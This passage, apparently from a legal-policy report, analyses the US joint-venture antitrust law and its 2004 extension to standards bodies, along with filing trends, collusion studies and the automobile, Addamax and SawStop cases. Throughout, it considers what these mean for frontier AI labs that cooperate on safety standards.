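Stockdale called the foreign-ownership rules in the earlier House bill "protectionist and misguided". That bill would have denied protection to any production venture with more than 30 percent foreign ownership, and it required the venture's facilities to be in the United States. Its sponsors wanted to encourage cooperation among American-owned companies. But foreign partners often had technology that American companies needed and access to markets abroad, which studies found were the two main reasons companies formed international ventures. Stockdale also feared that other countries would retaliate by restricting American companies in their own joint ventures, and cited congressional testimony from IBM's president on this point.

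The final law answered much of this criticism. Congress replaced the 30 percent cap with an equal-treatment test, which a foreign company can pass regardless of how much of the venture it owns. When Clinton signed the law, he promised to apply it in a way that honored American treaties. A foreign company that fails the test can still join a production venture, but the venture loses the limit on damages and nothing else. If anything, the test gives other governments a reason to treat American companies equally.

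Some critics had the opposite worry. Armstrong (1993), in *Transnational Production Joint Ventures and United States Antitrust Law*, argued that joint production with foreign rivals threatens the American market in ways that joint research does not, and that the bill's supporters had dismissed the danger. Imports may be the only thing holding down prices in a concentrated industry, and a joint factory could give the importer a reason to stop competing. Armstrong preferred a system modeled on European competition law, which he thought would give companies more certainty and consumers more protection. European rules at the time exempted some joint production that grew out of joint research, but competing manufacturers qualified only if their combined market share was 20 percent or less, a limit the Act does not impose.

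The objection still holds against the rule on location. A treaty can make a Canadian company eligible, but it does not remove the requirement that the venture's main plant be in the United States. If an American carmaker and a Canadian supplier build that plant in Ontario, the Act does not limit the damages they could owe in an American court, even if the same plant in Michigan would have qualified.

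## The 2004 extension to standards bodies, and why their members are not covered

Congress extended the Act again in June 2004 to cover organizations that write technical standards. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act gives them the same protections as joint ventures, and again only the limit on damages requires a notification, as the Justice Department (2004) explained that week. It sets no conditions on nationality or location.

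The protection covers only the standards organization. Companies whose engineers sit on its committees keep their ordinary antitrust liability, and critics said the law did not go far enough for that reason, according to *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004), a briefing by the law firm Venable. Frontier labs would normally take part in setting safety standards as members, so they would keep this liability too.

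### The five tests

Under section 4301(a)(8), a standards development organization must make voluntary consensus standards through procedures that meet five tests. The details come from a 1998 circular by the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. Congress summarized them in the bill's findings, printed in the Congressional Record on June 2, 2004.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
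| Openness | Notice to everyone known to be affected, a chance to take part, and ready access to information about proposed and final standards |
| Balance of interests | No single group of interested people dominates |
| Due process | People can state a position and have it considered |
| Appeals | People can appeal a decision that goes against them |
| Consensus | Substantial agreement on all material points, after considering every objection |

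The government does not certify that a standards body qualifies under the Act, so a court would decide if someone sued. The Act does not require accreditation by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that oversees American standards bodies, but accreditation would be useful evidence because ANSI also requires balance, an attempt to resolve objections, and a right of appeal.

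Once a body qualifies, section 4301(a)(7) covers nearly everything it does with a standard, including writing, revising and interpreting it, setting policies on patents, and checking whether products conform. A body that published a test for dangerous capabilities in AI models and then certified the models that passed would be covered for both.

For standards bodies, section 4301(c) excludes three activities: dividing markets, fixing prices, and exchanging commercial information, such as costs and sales, that the standard does not reasonably require. Joint ventures face eight exclusions, including one for agreements that restrict what members produce outside the venture. Standards bodies have no such exclusion and probably could not work under one. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly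 an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products".

### How the text leaves members out

The definition of a standards development organization ends with a sentence that excludes "the parties participating in" it. The bill that the House Judiciary Committee approved in May 2003 lacked this sentence, so Congress added it later, apparently to remove any doubt. Because of this exclusion, the rule of reason in section 4302(2) applies only to the organization's own conduct.

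Under section 4303(e), the limit on damages does not change the liability of anyone who meets three conditions:

1. They took part directly, or through an employee or agent, in standards work that violated antitrust law.
2. They are not a full-time employee of the standards body.
3. They are in a line of business likely to benefit directly from that work, or they work for a company that is.

A frontier lab whose researcher helped write an unlawful safety standard would normally meet all three conditions. Section 4304(c) uses nearly the same conditions to deny the benefit of the provision on legal fees. A separate rule in the 2004 law preserves the existing test for participants' conduct, whatever test applies to the organization. A court could therefore apply the rule of reason to the organization for a committee's decision, but the per se rule to a side agreement between the labs that arranged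 the decision.

A university researcher's position is less clear. Section 4303(e) preserves the liability of people with a commercial interest, which suggests that Congress thought other participants might benefit from the limit on damages. But the definition excludes all participants. Section 4304(c) applies only when a court finds a violation, so a lab that defeated a frivolous suit might still be able to claim its legal fees under section 4304(a).

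Suppose a standards body and three labs unlawfully keep a competing product off the market, which costs buyers $100 million. If the body has filed a notification that covers the work, it owes at most $100 million plus interest and legal fees. The labs are liable for $300 million, and the buyers can collect all of it from any one of them, so the buyers' lawyers would have good reason to concentrate on the labs.

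### Hydrolevel and Allied Tube

Two Supreme Court cases help explain why Congress did not cover the members of standards bodies. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a company, McDonnell & Miller, that used a standards committee against a new competitor. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. In 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades.

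A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the chairman drafted a letter asking whether the society's code allowed a device with a time delay, a feature of Hydrolevel's product. The chairman then wrote the reply, which the society sent out on its stationery. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen passed that on to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

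The other defendants settled, so the society, a nonprofit, went to trial alone. The Supreme Court held it liable because its volunteers had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for the society. The society had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved their conduct. The Court said this rule would reward the society for not finding out what its volunteers were doing. Three justices dissented, partly because treble damages could cripple a nonprofit that had gained nothing from the scheme. The jury had awarded $3.3 million before trebling, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003).

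The defendant in *Allied Tube* was a company that had taken part in the standards process. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 a manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, worked with other steel interests to recruit 230 people to vote against the proposal at the association's annual meeting. The group spent more than $100,000 on memberships and expenses, and directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

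The jury found Allied Tube liable and awarded $3.8 million before trebling, even though it also found that the company had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Allied Tube argued that it had the same immunity as a company lobbying a legislature. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose decision makers included people with an economic interest in restraining trade. A frontier lab that packed a working group to block a competitor's safety method could face a similar claim, even if it sincerely thought the method was dangerous.

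### Why Congress protected only the organization

Congress found that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations in their work and usually have little money to defend themselves. In 1995 Congress had also told federal agencies to use private standards where practicable, and these then replaced thousands of government standards. The private replacements lacked the protection from antitrust suits that government standards generally have.

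The evidence for the 2004 extension was better than the evidence had been for the 1984 and 1993 laws. James Shannon, president of the National Fire Protection Association, told a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2003 that several plaintiffs had sued his organization, although none had won. He said a Justice Department official had called the association the first group seeking antitrust relief that had "actually been sued". Another standards body, ASTM, was sued over a standard it wrote at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency. The standard raised the number of approved methods for assessing underground storage tanks from one to four. Opponents took part in the process for six years before suing, and the parties settled under seal in 2002.

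Much of Shannon's complaint was about the cost of defending such suits, even those that courts dismissed. A limit on damages does not reduce that cost, though it may make a standards body less worth suing.

The case for protecting members was weaker, since they can profit from a biased standard. The 2004 law would treat the defendants in the two Supreme Court cases differently. If the engineering society had filed a notification that covered its boiler code, it would have owed $3.3 million plus interest instead of $9.9 million. That reduction is uncertain, because a plaintiff could argue that an answer written by one man, with no real safeguards, did not come from a procedure that passed the five tests. Allied Tube would still owe $11.4 million. Congress was not relaxing the rules for companies, since the same statute raised the maximum prison term for antitrust crimes from three years to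 ten.

### How ASTM files

ASTM, now called ASTM International, first filed on September 15, 2004, five days before the deadline for work already under way. It now files several times a year. The notice that the Department of Justice published on April 21, 2025 covers work that ASTM began between December 20, 2024 and February 17, 2025, the day it filed. The notice does not list individual standards but refers readers to ASTM's website for them.

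Under section 4305(a)(2), a standards body discloses its name, its main place of business, and documents showing the nature and scope of its work, but not the names of its members. A joint venture has to report every change of membership to keep its protection, but a standards body does not, because its members get no protection from the filing.

The filing deadline is 90 days after the standards activity starts. ASTM's previous filing, on December 20, 2024, included work dating back to September 9, 102 days earlier. The Act sets no explicit deadline for additional notifications, so the limit on damages may still cover the older work, but a plaintiff could argue that ASTM filed too late.

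### Which AI standards bodies could qualify

The easiest way to develop an AI safety standard is through an established body that already files under the Act, such as ASTM or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In a December 2024 filing, IEEE reported 51 new standards and 17 revisions. It also disclosed "pre-standards activities". These might suit labs that are not ready to draft a standard, but it is debatable whether such early work counts as standards development.

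Foreign bodies are eligible too, because the definition covers any "domestic or international organization" that meets the five tests. The International Organization for Standardization, which has published a management standard for AI, could qualify. A government agency that wrote its own AI standards would have little need for the Act.

An invitation-only group of labs would almost certainly fail to qualify as a standards body. A safety standard affects smaller developers, business customers and outside researchers, and the openness test requires that they all have a chance to take part. If only labs voted, the group would also fail the balance test, even if it published drafts for comment and added an appeals panel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, would face the same problem if it tried to qualify.

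Even with open membership, a standards body would also need to limit how many votes any one interest can hold. Anyone could join the fire protection association before its 1980 meeting, and the steel companies took advantage of that. Large labs have the staff and money to do the same in an AI working group.

A group that fails the five tests may still be acting lawfully. It might qualify as a joint venture if its purpose is to test models or exchange research information, and the Act would then protect the labs themselves. But the Act would not protect an agreement among the venture's members to withhold any model that fails their test, because section 4301(b)(2) excludes agreements that restrict what members provide to customers. Labs could develop the test as a joint venture and then submit it to a qualifying standards body, with each organization filing its own notification.

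### What a lab gains from a qualifying body

A lab that works through a qualifying body gets a better defense on the merits, even though the Act does not limit its damages. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can significantly help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and are set through procedures that keep members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. This is why most lower courts applied the rule of reason to product standards. A lab accused of using a safety standard to exclude competitors could point to the body's open committee, published drafts and right of appeal.

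That defense is stronger for the standard itself than for what labs do afterwards. A lab that decides on its own to follow a finished standard has made no agreement with its competitors. But if several labs promise one another to follow it, or to hold back models until the standard is ready, that is a separate agreement, which the standards body's protection does not cover.

### The case for governing AI through private standards

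In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are a better practical way to govern AI than traditional regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, because standards draw on the expertise of people close to the technology, adapt faster, and work across borders. Companies can also try competing standards and keep the ones that work best. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards are not binding and that industry may capture the process, but they think careful design and government support can manage both problems.

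Antitrust law affects which private bodies could do this work safely, though it is not among the main challenges Mueller and Yoo discuss. They count industry consortia made up mostly of companies as standards development organizations, but many of these would probably fail the Act's balance test. The safeguards they want against capture are similar to those a body needs to qualify under the Act, so a body that adopted them would also improve its legal position.

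Those safeguards take time, however, which weakens the argument that standards can keep up with AI. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge a tension between speed and legitimacy. A standards body has to notify the people affected, answer their objections and hear appeals, but a lab may want a safety test in place before it releases its next model. A joint venture can move faster because it has no duty to consult anyone outside it.

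## How often firms have filed since 1985, and what the filings show

The number of new joint ventures that filed under the Act each year rose from 1985 to a peak in 1995, then fell to a fraction of that level. Economists have offered competing explanations for the drop.

Most of what researchers know about these ventures comes from the notices in the Federal Register. Albert Link, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, began collecting the notices in 1985 with a grant from the National Science Foundation. His database, CORE (short for "cooperative research"), has one entry for each venture, dated by the day its notice appeared. Nicholas Vonortas of George Washington University built a second database from the same notices.

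### The count from 1985 to 2012

Link (2021), in *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database*, counts 1,046 ventures from 1985 through 2012. According to *Research and Development*, an earlier overview from the National Science Foundation, the CORE database held 913 ventures by the end of 2003, of which 389 dated from before 1994 and 524 from 1994 or later. If Link did not revise the older entries, about 133 more were added from 2004 through 2012.

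| Period | New ventures in CORE | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1993 | 389 | 43 |
| 1994–2003 | 524 | 52 |
| 2004–2012 | 133 | 15 |

The average for the middle period hides a steep fall, since only 22 new ventures registered in 2003.

Figures for single months and years are less reliable, because they depend partly on how fast the Justice Department worked. Link, Paton and Siegel (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, count about five new ventures a month in the early years, but 22 in February 1985, when companies that were already cooperating rushed to file under the new law. The busiest month through 1998 was December 1995, with 24, just after the office that handles the notices finished a reorganization that had closed it for several months.

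Some other counts fit CORE well. Vonortas found 785 ventures through 1999, and *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, by the Justice Department economist Majewski, gave a total of 942 around 2004. But *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 575 ventures by the end of 1994. CORE could match that only if 186 ventures had appeared in 1994 alone. The Congressional Research Service reports 1,343 filings by August 2009, about 300 more than CORE held three years later. That figure may include standards bodies, which began filing in 2004, or ventures that do no research. The total number of ventures remains uncertain, although the decline after 1995 is well established.

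### How to count since 2012

Link's series stops in 2012, and no later one seems to exist. Notices still appear, but counting them would greatly overstate the number of new ventures, because one venture can produce several notices a year.

A better method is to count each venture once, in the year of its first notice, leaving out later notices of "changes in its membership" or additional projects. Standards bodies should be listed separately. Under this method, the defense consortium adds one venture to 2024 and none to 2025, even though one of its later updates takes up seven pages of the Federal Register. ASTM International's April 2025 notice also adds nothing, because it is an update from a standards body.

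Established ventures were still updating their filings in late 2025. America's DataHub Consortium reported new members on September 22, according to PRIA's *America's DataHub Grows*, a page on a website that summarizes regulations. The Department did not publish the notice until 2026. But nobody seems to have counted first notices for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether new ventures now form faster than they did from 2004 to 2012, when about 15 formed each year.

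### Why filings fell after 1995

Link and his two coauthors modeled the number of new ventures each month from March 1985 to December 1998. They found more filings when the U.S. trade balance in advanced technology was worse, which fits the hope behind the 1984 law that American rivals would join forces against foreign competitors. Pressure from those competitors had eased by the late 1990s, as American companies' share of the world's high-technology markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998.

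Their second explanation is a cut in federal money. The Advanced Technology Program, run by the Commerce Department, shared the cost of risky early-stage research with companies. Link and colleagues tested statistically for a change in the pattern of filings, without assuming when it happened. The results pointed to December 1991, nine months after the program's first awards. The program's budget then fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. They concluded that the program had encouraged companies to do research together.

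The program's budget may have affected the number of filings directly. A rule titled *Registration* (15 CFR 295.24) required a joint venture that won an award to notify the Justice Department and the FTC before it received any money. The Congressional Research Service reports that the program had funded 824 projects when it ended in 2007, about 28 percent of them joint ventures. That is roughly 230 ventures, equal to more than a fifth of the total in CORE. The rule's wording dates from 1998, and it is unclear what the program required before then. If it always required notification, cutting its budget would have reduced filings even if companies were cooperating as much as ever. The program that replaced it in 2008 had the same requirement, under *Joint venture registration* (15 CFR 296.7), but lost its funding in 2012.

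The model's other results are less stable. Filings at first seemed to rise with industrial production. This surprised the researchers, who had expected companies to share research costs when money was short, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for the 1991 change. Filings rose and fell only once in the period they studied, and many other things were changing at the same time, so the possible causes are hard to separate with these data.

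Companies seem to have kept cooperating. In 2003, when 22 new ventures registered under the Act, researchers in Maastricht used press reports to count 695 new technology alliances worldwide, the highest number up to then. Alliances between American companies had been the largest group in most years since 1980. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Maastricht database covers foreign companies and research contracts, and more than half of the 2003 alliances were in biotechnology. Still, so many alliances alongside so few filings suggest that many American companies were cooperating without using the Act.

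### Who files

Most of the ventures have been in manufacturing. Of the 446 that registered between 1994 and 2003 and have an industry listed in CORE, two-thirds were in electrical equipment, transportation equipment, chemicals (which includes drugs), or computers and electronics. Another 7 percent were in professional and technical services. In the first decade of filings, most ventures worked on production processes.

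By 2003, 15 percent of the ventures in CORE had a university as a research member and 12 percent had a federal laboratory. Government involvement was probably wider. Majewski found that about 37 percent of the 142 ventures that had included their contracts in their filings had some tie to a federal agency. Some received grants, others planned to bid for a defense contract, and others did part of their research at a national laboratory.

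Foreign members are common too, though good figures are scarce. In Link's survey of 117 ventures, 37 gave a reason for including a foreign company. The surveyed ventures may not be typical, because 38 of them (32%) gave a reason for including a university, about twice the share of ventures in CORE that had a university member.

Most venture members are small, but the firms that join the most ventures are very large. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) could match only 1,013 of the 5,755 businesses in Vonortas's database to a database of publicly traded companies. The rest were mostly small firms. Traded companies in a venture had average assets of $8.7 billion, compared with $1.1 billion for other traded companies. Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each belonged to more than 70 ventures, and IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple each belonged to more than 20.

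Duso and colleagues also tested what predicts whether a company joins a venture. Larger companies and those that spent more on research were more likely to join any kind of venture. Companies with more patents were more likely to join ventures with competitors, but slightly less likely to join those with companies in other industries.

Rivals who join a venture often do their research separately. Majewski found that direct competitors tended to pay an outside organization to do the work, which let them share the cost without showing each other how they operated. Many other ventures had each company do part of the project in its own laboratory. Majewski concluded that many ventures never produced the exchange of know-how that Congress had wanted. The contracts Majewski studied came from only 15 percent of registered ventures, but officials said they knew of no reason these would differ from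 the rest. Adams and Link, who studied ventures in the Advanced Technology Program, found that partners who brought a product to market also usually did so separately, to avoid splitting the revenue.

### Ventures that never appear in the record

Filing is voluntary, except where a funding program requires it, so a company that cooperates without filing does not appear in either database. Some companies have little reason to file, because they are too small to be likely targets for an antitrust suit or because their venture does business only abroad and gains nothing from a limit on American damages. Others may be content with the protections that apply without a notification, or may not want to draw the agencies' attention. The ventures on record are therefore not a random sample of joint research, and it is hard to know in which direction the sample is biased.

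The notices also omit the budgets and results of the ventures that do file, so a project between two companies counts the same as a consortium with hundreds of members. Ventures don't report when they end either, so the filings don't show how many are active. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, assumed that a venture ended in the last year a new member joined. That gives an average life of three years, but it would treat a stable group that never recruits anyone as ending at once.

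### Did the Act create more ventures?

The filings cannot show directly whether the Act increased joint research, because they began with the Act and there are no earlier filings to compare them with. The burst of notices in February 1985 suggests that some of the first filers were already working together. But Majewski reports that few research consortia existed before 1984 outside regulated industries such as gas and electricity, and that many organizations that run research projects for groups of companies appeared soon after the law passed.

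Link used a survey to ask ventures more directly whether they would have pursued their projects without the 1984 law. Some said they would have, and others said they would not. These answers are useful but weak evidence because they depend on people's memories of decisions that may have been made many years earlier. The survey also covered only about one in nine of the ventures in CORE, and by design it missed any company that the Act had failed to persuade.

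The 1993 extension to production gives better evidence of the incentive to file, because filings can be compared before and after it. If the limit on damages were a strong incentive, offering it to a new class of ventures should have increased filings. Filings did rise for two more years, but the test that found a change in December 1991 did not find one in 1993, and filings were falling within three years of the extension.

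This suggests that by the 1990s, factors such as federal grants and foreign competition had more influence on whether companies filed than the limit on damages did. The limit may still have had an effect in 1984, when it was new.

### Did ventures help companies collude?

Economists have long worried that rivals who meet to plan research will end up discussing prices. A joint venture could help them collude in several ways. It gives them a shared asset that they can withhold from anyone who cheats on a price agreement. Sharing technology makes their costs more alike, which makes it easier to settle on one price. And a company that cooperates honestly on research may convince its rivals that it would also stick to a price agreement. Other models predict the opposite effect. In one, rivals that develop a product together find collusion harder to sustain.

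Duso and colleagues used changes in market share to look for collusion. Companies that collude raise their prices and lose customers to competitors outside the group, while companies that use joint research to cut their costs can charge less and gain customers. A venture may do both, and the change in its members' market share shows which effect is larger. This method requires no data on prices or costs, which companies rarely disclose.

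The study covered 1986 to 1999 and compared members with nonmembers in the same industry, allowing for research spending and each company's earlier market share. The table gives the estimated effect over three years. A company's network is the share of its competitors that it meets across all its ventures, and a "large" network is in the top quarter.

| Type of participation | Change in market share (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
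|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | No |
| Venture with no competitors | +3.4 | Yes, but see below |
| Venture with competitors, on average | −0.2 | No |
| Small network of competitors | +0.4 | No |
| Medium network of competitors | −0.9 | Weakly |
| Large network of competitors | −2.8 | Yes |

The average venture had no measurable effect, even when its members were competitors. Large networks are more worrying, because their members lost 2.8 points of market share, about a sixth of their 16 percent average. Companies with many partners outside their own industry gained market share, which is evidence against an explanation Duso and colleagues considered, that big groups are badly run.

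Researchers estimated that collusion starts to outweigh the savings from joint research once a company's network includes more than 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 companies that had ever joined a venture with a competitor, 198 exceeded that share. In 1991, 16 of the 34 companies in the computer industry exceeded it.

Frontier labs would easily cross the threshold. If three of ten labs formed a joint venture, each would meet two of its nine competitors there, or 22 percent. But the estimate is not very precise and comes mostly from much larger industries, with a median of 34 companies, so it would be a poor guide to a market with ten.

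The gain for ventures without competitors is also less certain than Duso and colleagues suggest. They call it significant at the 5 percent level, but its standard error is 2 points, which makes it significant only at the 10 percent level in the usual two-sided test. Some of the networks may also include ventures that had quietly ended. And a company may join research ventures because its sales are already slipping, in which case the ventures did not cause the loss. The study tries to correct for this by using earlier data on size and patents to predict which companies would join, but such corrections are never complete. Duso and colleagues published a version of the study in 2014 that uses the same test and again links large networks to collusion.

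Sovinsky used a change in antitrust policy instead. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency program much more generous. The first company to report a price-fixing scheme, along with its executives, now automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation had begun. The next year the Department extended leniency to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Price fixing became riskier, because any member of a scheme could gain by reporting the others, but the benefits of joint research stayed the same. Sovinsky reasoned that if companies then became less likely to join ventures, some had been joining partly to collude.

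The study combined CORE with company data for 1986 to 2001 on three industries with a history of antitrust cases. The ranges come from using broader and narrower definitions of each market.

| Industry | Average fall in the probability of joining | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum refining | 33% | 24–54% |

An earlier version by Sovinsky and Helland estimated the falls at 33, 34 and 27 percent, so the direction of the result has been more consistent across versions than its size.

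Much else changed in the mid-1990s, and Sovinsky warns that the estimates may include some effects of the internet boom, the first smartphones and the aftermath of AT&T's breakup. Cuts to the Advanced Technology Program at about the same time reduced filings by ventures that had no intention of colluding.

Sovinsky's main answer is to ask whether the policy's effect depended on how useful a venture would be to a cartel. The measure of this is

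market power = (sum of members' squared market shares) ÷ (sum of all companies' squared market shares)

with both sums taken over a single industry. If four of eight equal-sized companies join a venture, the result is one half, and if all eight join, it is 1. Some unrelated event in 1993 might have discouraged companies from joining ventures in general, but it is less likely to have had an effect that varied with this measure. Sovinsky also found that the leniency policy had no significant effect on companies' research spending or patents, which supports the assumption that it changed only the value of colluding.

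The two studies use different methods and reach compatible conclusions. A laboratory experiment by Suetens, which both cite, also found that cooperation on research makes price collusion easier. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence that some ventures helped their members collude, but they don't identify which ones. Several memory-chip makers that pleaded guilty to fixing prices had belonged to research ventures together, but they could have agreed on prices outside those ventures.

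Sovinsky's result has a further weakness. CORE records only filings, so a company that became nervous after 1993 and stopped working with its rivals would look the same as one that kept working with them but stopped filing.

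## Joint ventures that were sued: car makers, the Open Software Foundation and table-saw makers

Filing under the Act has not prevented lawsuits against joint ventures. A software company sued a research consortium that had filed under the Act in 1991, and in 2014 an inventor's company sued a group of table-saw makers, some of which had filed notices for two joint safety projects. The Act did not determine the outcome of either case. An older dispute over joint research by car makers ended before the Act existed, but it shows what the government feared from such projects.

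In the car and saw cases, the plaintiffs claimed that competing manufacturers had used joint safety research to keep safety technology off the market. AI labs that do safety research together could face the same accusation.

### Car makers and pollution control

In the 1960s motor vehicles caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, and the federal government encouraged car makers to develop a remedy together. In early 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in Los Angeles. The suit accused them of cooperating since 1953 in "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The Department named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but did not sue them.

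As the court summarized the complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government alleged that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from outsiders. A plausible motive is that all of them were better off if none installed a good pollution device first. Such a device made a car more expensive and did little to help sell it, but if one company had installed one, regulators could have told the others to match it.

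The case never went to trial because, after eight months of negotiation, the two sides proposed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. The court invited California, Los Angeles and other interested parties to comment and entered the decree on October 29, 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). New York City appealed to the Supreme Court in 1970 without success, though the citations collected in vLex's *City of New York v. United States* (1970) differ on whether the Court affirmed the decree or dismissed the appeal.

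Twenty-two states, along with various localities and individuals, also sued over the alleged 16-year conspiracy, but a federal appeals court dismissed their cases in 1976 (ELR, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). The plaintiffs could not use the decree as initial proof of a violation because the companies had settled before any witness testified.

By 1981 the Justice Department had agreed not to renew the decree, but that November a judge vacated the order approving the agreement because the Department had not published the required explanation of how the change would affect competition. The court modified the decree in 1982. Two years later Congress passed the Act, which protects the kind of technical exchange that the decree had forbidden.

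The Act would probably not have protected the conduct the government alleged. Joint research on pollution devices fits the definition in section 4301(a)(6). But section 4301(b)(2) excludes an agreement on what members will offer their customers, which would include an agreement on when to start selling cars with the devices. Section 4301(b)(3) excludes an agreement that keeps members from doing other research of their own, unless the venture needs it to protect confidential information or results. A court could still have applied the rule of reason to these agreements, but section 4302 would not have required it to.

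The limit on damages would not have mattered in the government's case, because the Department wanted an injunction. It might have mattered to the 22 states, but a notification describing joint research would not have covered a secret agreement to delay, so the states could still have asked for treble damages. The 2026 suit over an alleged slowdown in AI development also concerns delay, though customers brought it, not the government.

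### Addamax and the Open Software Foundation

The second dispute involved a venture that had filed, the Open Software Foundation. Several large computer makers, including Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and IBM, set it up in May 1988 to do research and development together. AT&T had invented Unix, a popular operating system for larger computers, and was developing a version of it with Sun Microsystems. It had also begun to restrict its Unix licenses. The other manufacturers wanted an alternative to AT&T's version and said they feared that AT&T would shut their own versions out of the market.

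Addamax, a small company founded in 1986, made security software for Unix that met the government's B-1 rating. Only AT&T, Addamax and SecureWare were making such software at the time. In November 1989 the foundation asked Addamax and SecureWare to bid for the security component of its new system, and in December it chose SecureWare. One witness later agreed that the choice had been between a Cadillac, Addamax's product, and a Chevette. By 1991 Addamax was turning away new buyers for its B-1 software, and in April it sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital.

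Addamax's main theory was about buying power. According to a district court opinion in *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation*, the company alleged that the foundation's sponsors competed to buy software from independent developers as well as to sell finished systems. If the biggest buyers of security software bargained together, they could force its price below the competitive level. Addamax called this price fixing and a boycott, and asked the court to apply the per se rule.

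In May 1995 the trial judge rejected the per se claims but let the rule-of-reason claims continue, because the defendants' market power and the effect on competition were disputed questions of fact. The two sides then made the unusual agreement that the judge would assume the defendants had broken the law and first decide whether this had hurt Addamax. After a 12-day trial without a jury, he found in May 1997 that it had not. Addamax had entered a risky market late, with a product that was too expensive and too complex, and it had begun losing customers before the foundation chose SecureWare.

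The appeals court affirmed that judgment in September 1998. In *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software*, Boudin (1998) notes that the foundation had registered under the 1984 law but adds that this status had "no direct importance for the issues before us". The opinion gives no filing date.

Each of the Act's protections turned out to be unnecessary, unused or unavailable:

- **Rule of reason (4302).** Boudin reached the same result from ordinary antitrust law. Unless a joint venture is a complete sham, the per se rule rarely applies to it, and the foundation was making a real product. Its decisions about which components to buy, and at what price, were part of that work.
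- **Limit on damages (4303).** Addamax won no damages, so there was nothing to limit.
- **Legal fees (4304).** The defendants won, but they would have had trouble showing that the suit was baseless or in bad faith, since part of the case survived until trial and the appeals court wrote that Addamax's brief "deserves to be taken seriously".

If Addamax had won, the Act might have made a large difference to its damages. The foundation's choice of a component for a system it was developing looks like research and development covered by the Act. An agreement among the sponsors on what each would pay for security software in its own products would be much harder to fit into the 1984 definition, which did not extend to production. The judge would then have had to work out how much of Addamax's loss came from the choice and how much from the agreement, and treble only the damages from the agreement.

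Boudin also warned that a joint venture is not "'per se' legal". The foundation and its sponsors were in litigation for more than seven years with a disappointed supplier over a single purchasing decision. A research consortium can easily overlook the risk of such a suit. If several AI labs jointly chose one company's tool for monitoring their models, a company they rejected could bring a similar claim.

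### SawStop and the table-saw makers

In the 1990s Stephen Gass invented a device that detects when a person touches a table saw's blade and stops the blade almost at once, so the user gets a small nick instead of a serious injury. His company, SawStop, showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000, using a hot dog in place of a finger. It then offered licenses to the major saw makers for about 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price.

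Several table-saw makers negotiated with SawStop, but none took a license. In January 2002 Ryobi agreed to pay a royalty of 3 percent at first and more later, but it stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct a small ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1 percent, on terms that would have made SawStop responsible for various risks. SawStop gave up on licensing and began selling its own saws in 2004.

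Ten years later, in February 2014, SawStop sued nearly two dozen manufacturers and related companies. It alleged three conspiracies, which Agee (2015), in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc*, sets out in detail:

1. In October 2001, during the annual meeting of the Power Tool Institute, their trade association, the makers agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. They then chose none. If one company had adopted it, people injured on other saws could have argued in court that those saws were needlessly dangerous.
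2. In February 2003 they voted as a bloc on a safety panel at Underwriters Laboratories, a private standards organization, to defeat Gass's proposal to require the technology on every table saw.
3. They later wrote blade-guard standards of their own to raise SawStop's costs and keep its technology from spreading.

The makers' joint research was part of the third claim. SawStop called their 2003 venture a "smokescreen" to fend off the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, which could have made the technology mandatory.

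A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the whole case, *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. et al*, in July 2014. He reasoned that companies still negotiating licenses in 2002 could not have agreed in 2001 to refuse them. He also thought it natural for the makers to look for a cheaper alternative together. His opinion discusses the 2003 venture but does not mention the Act.

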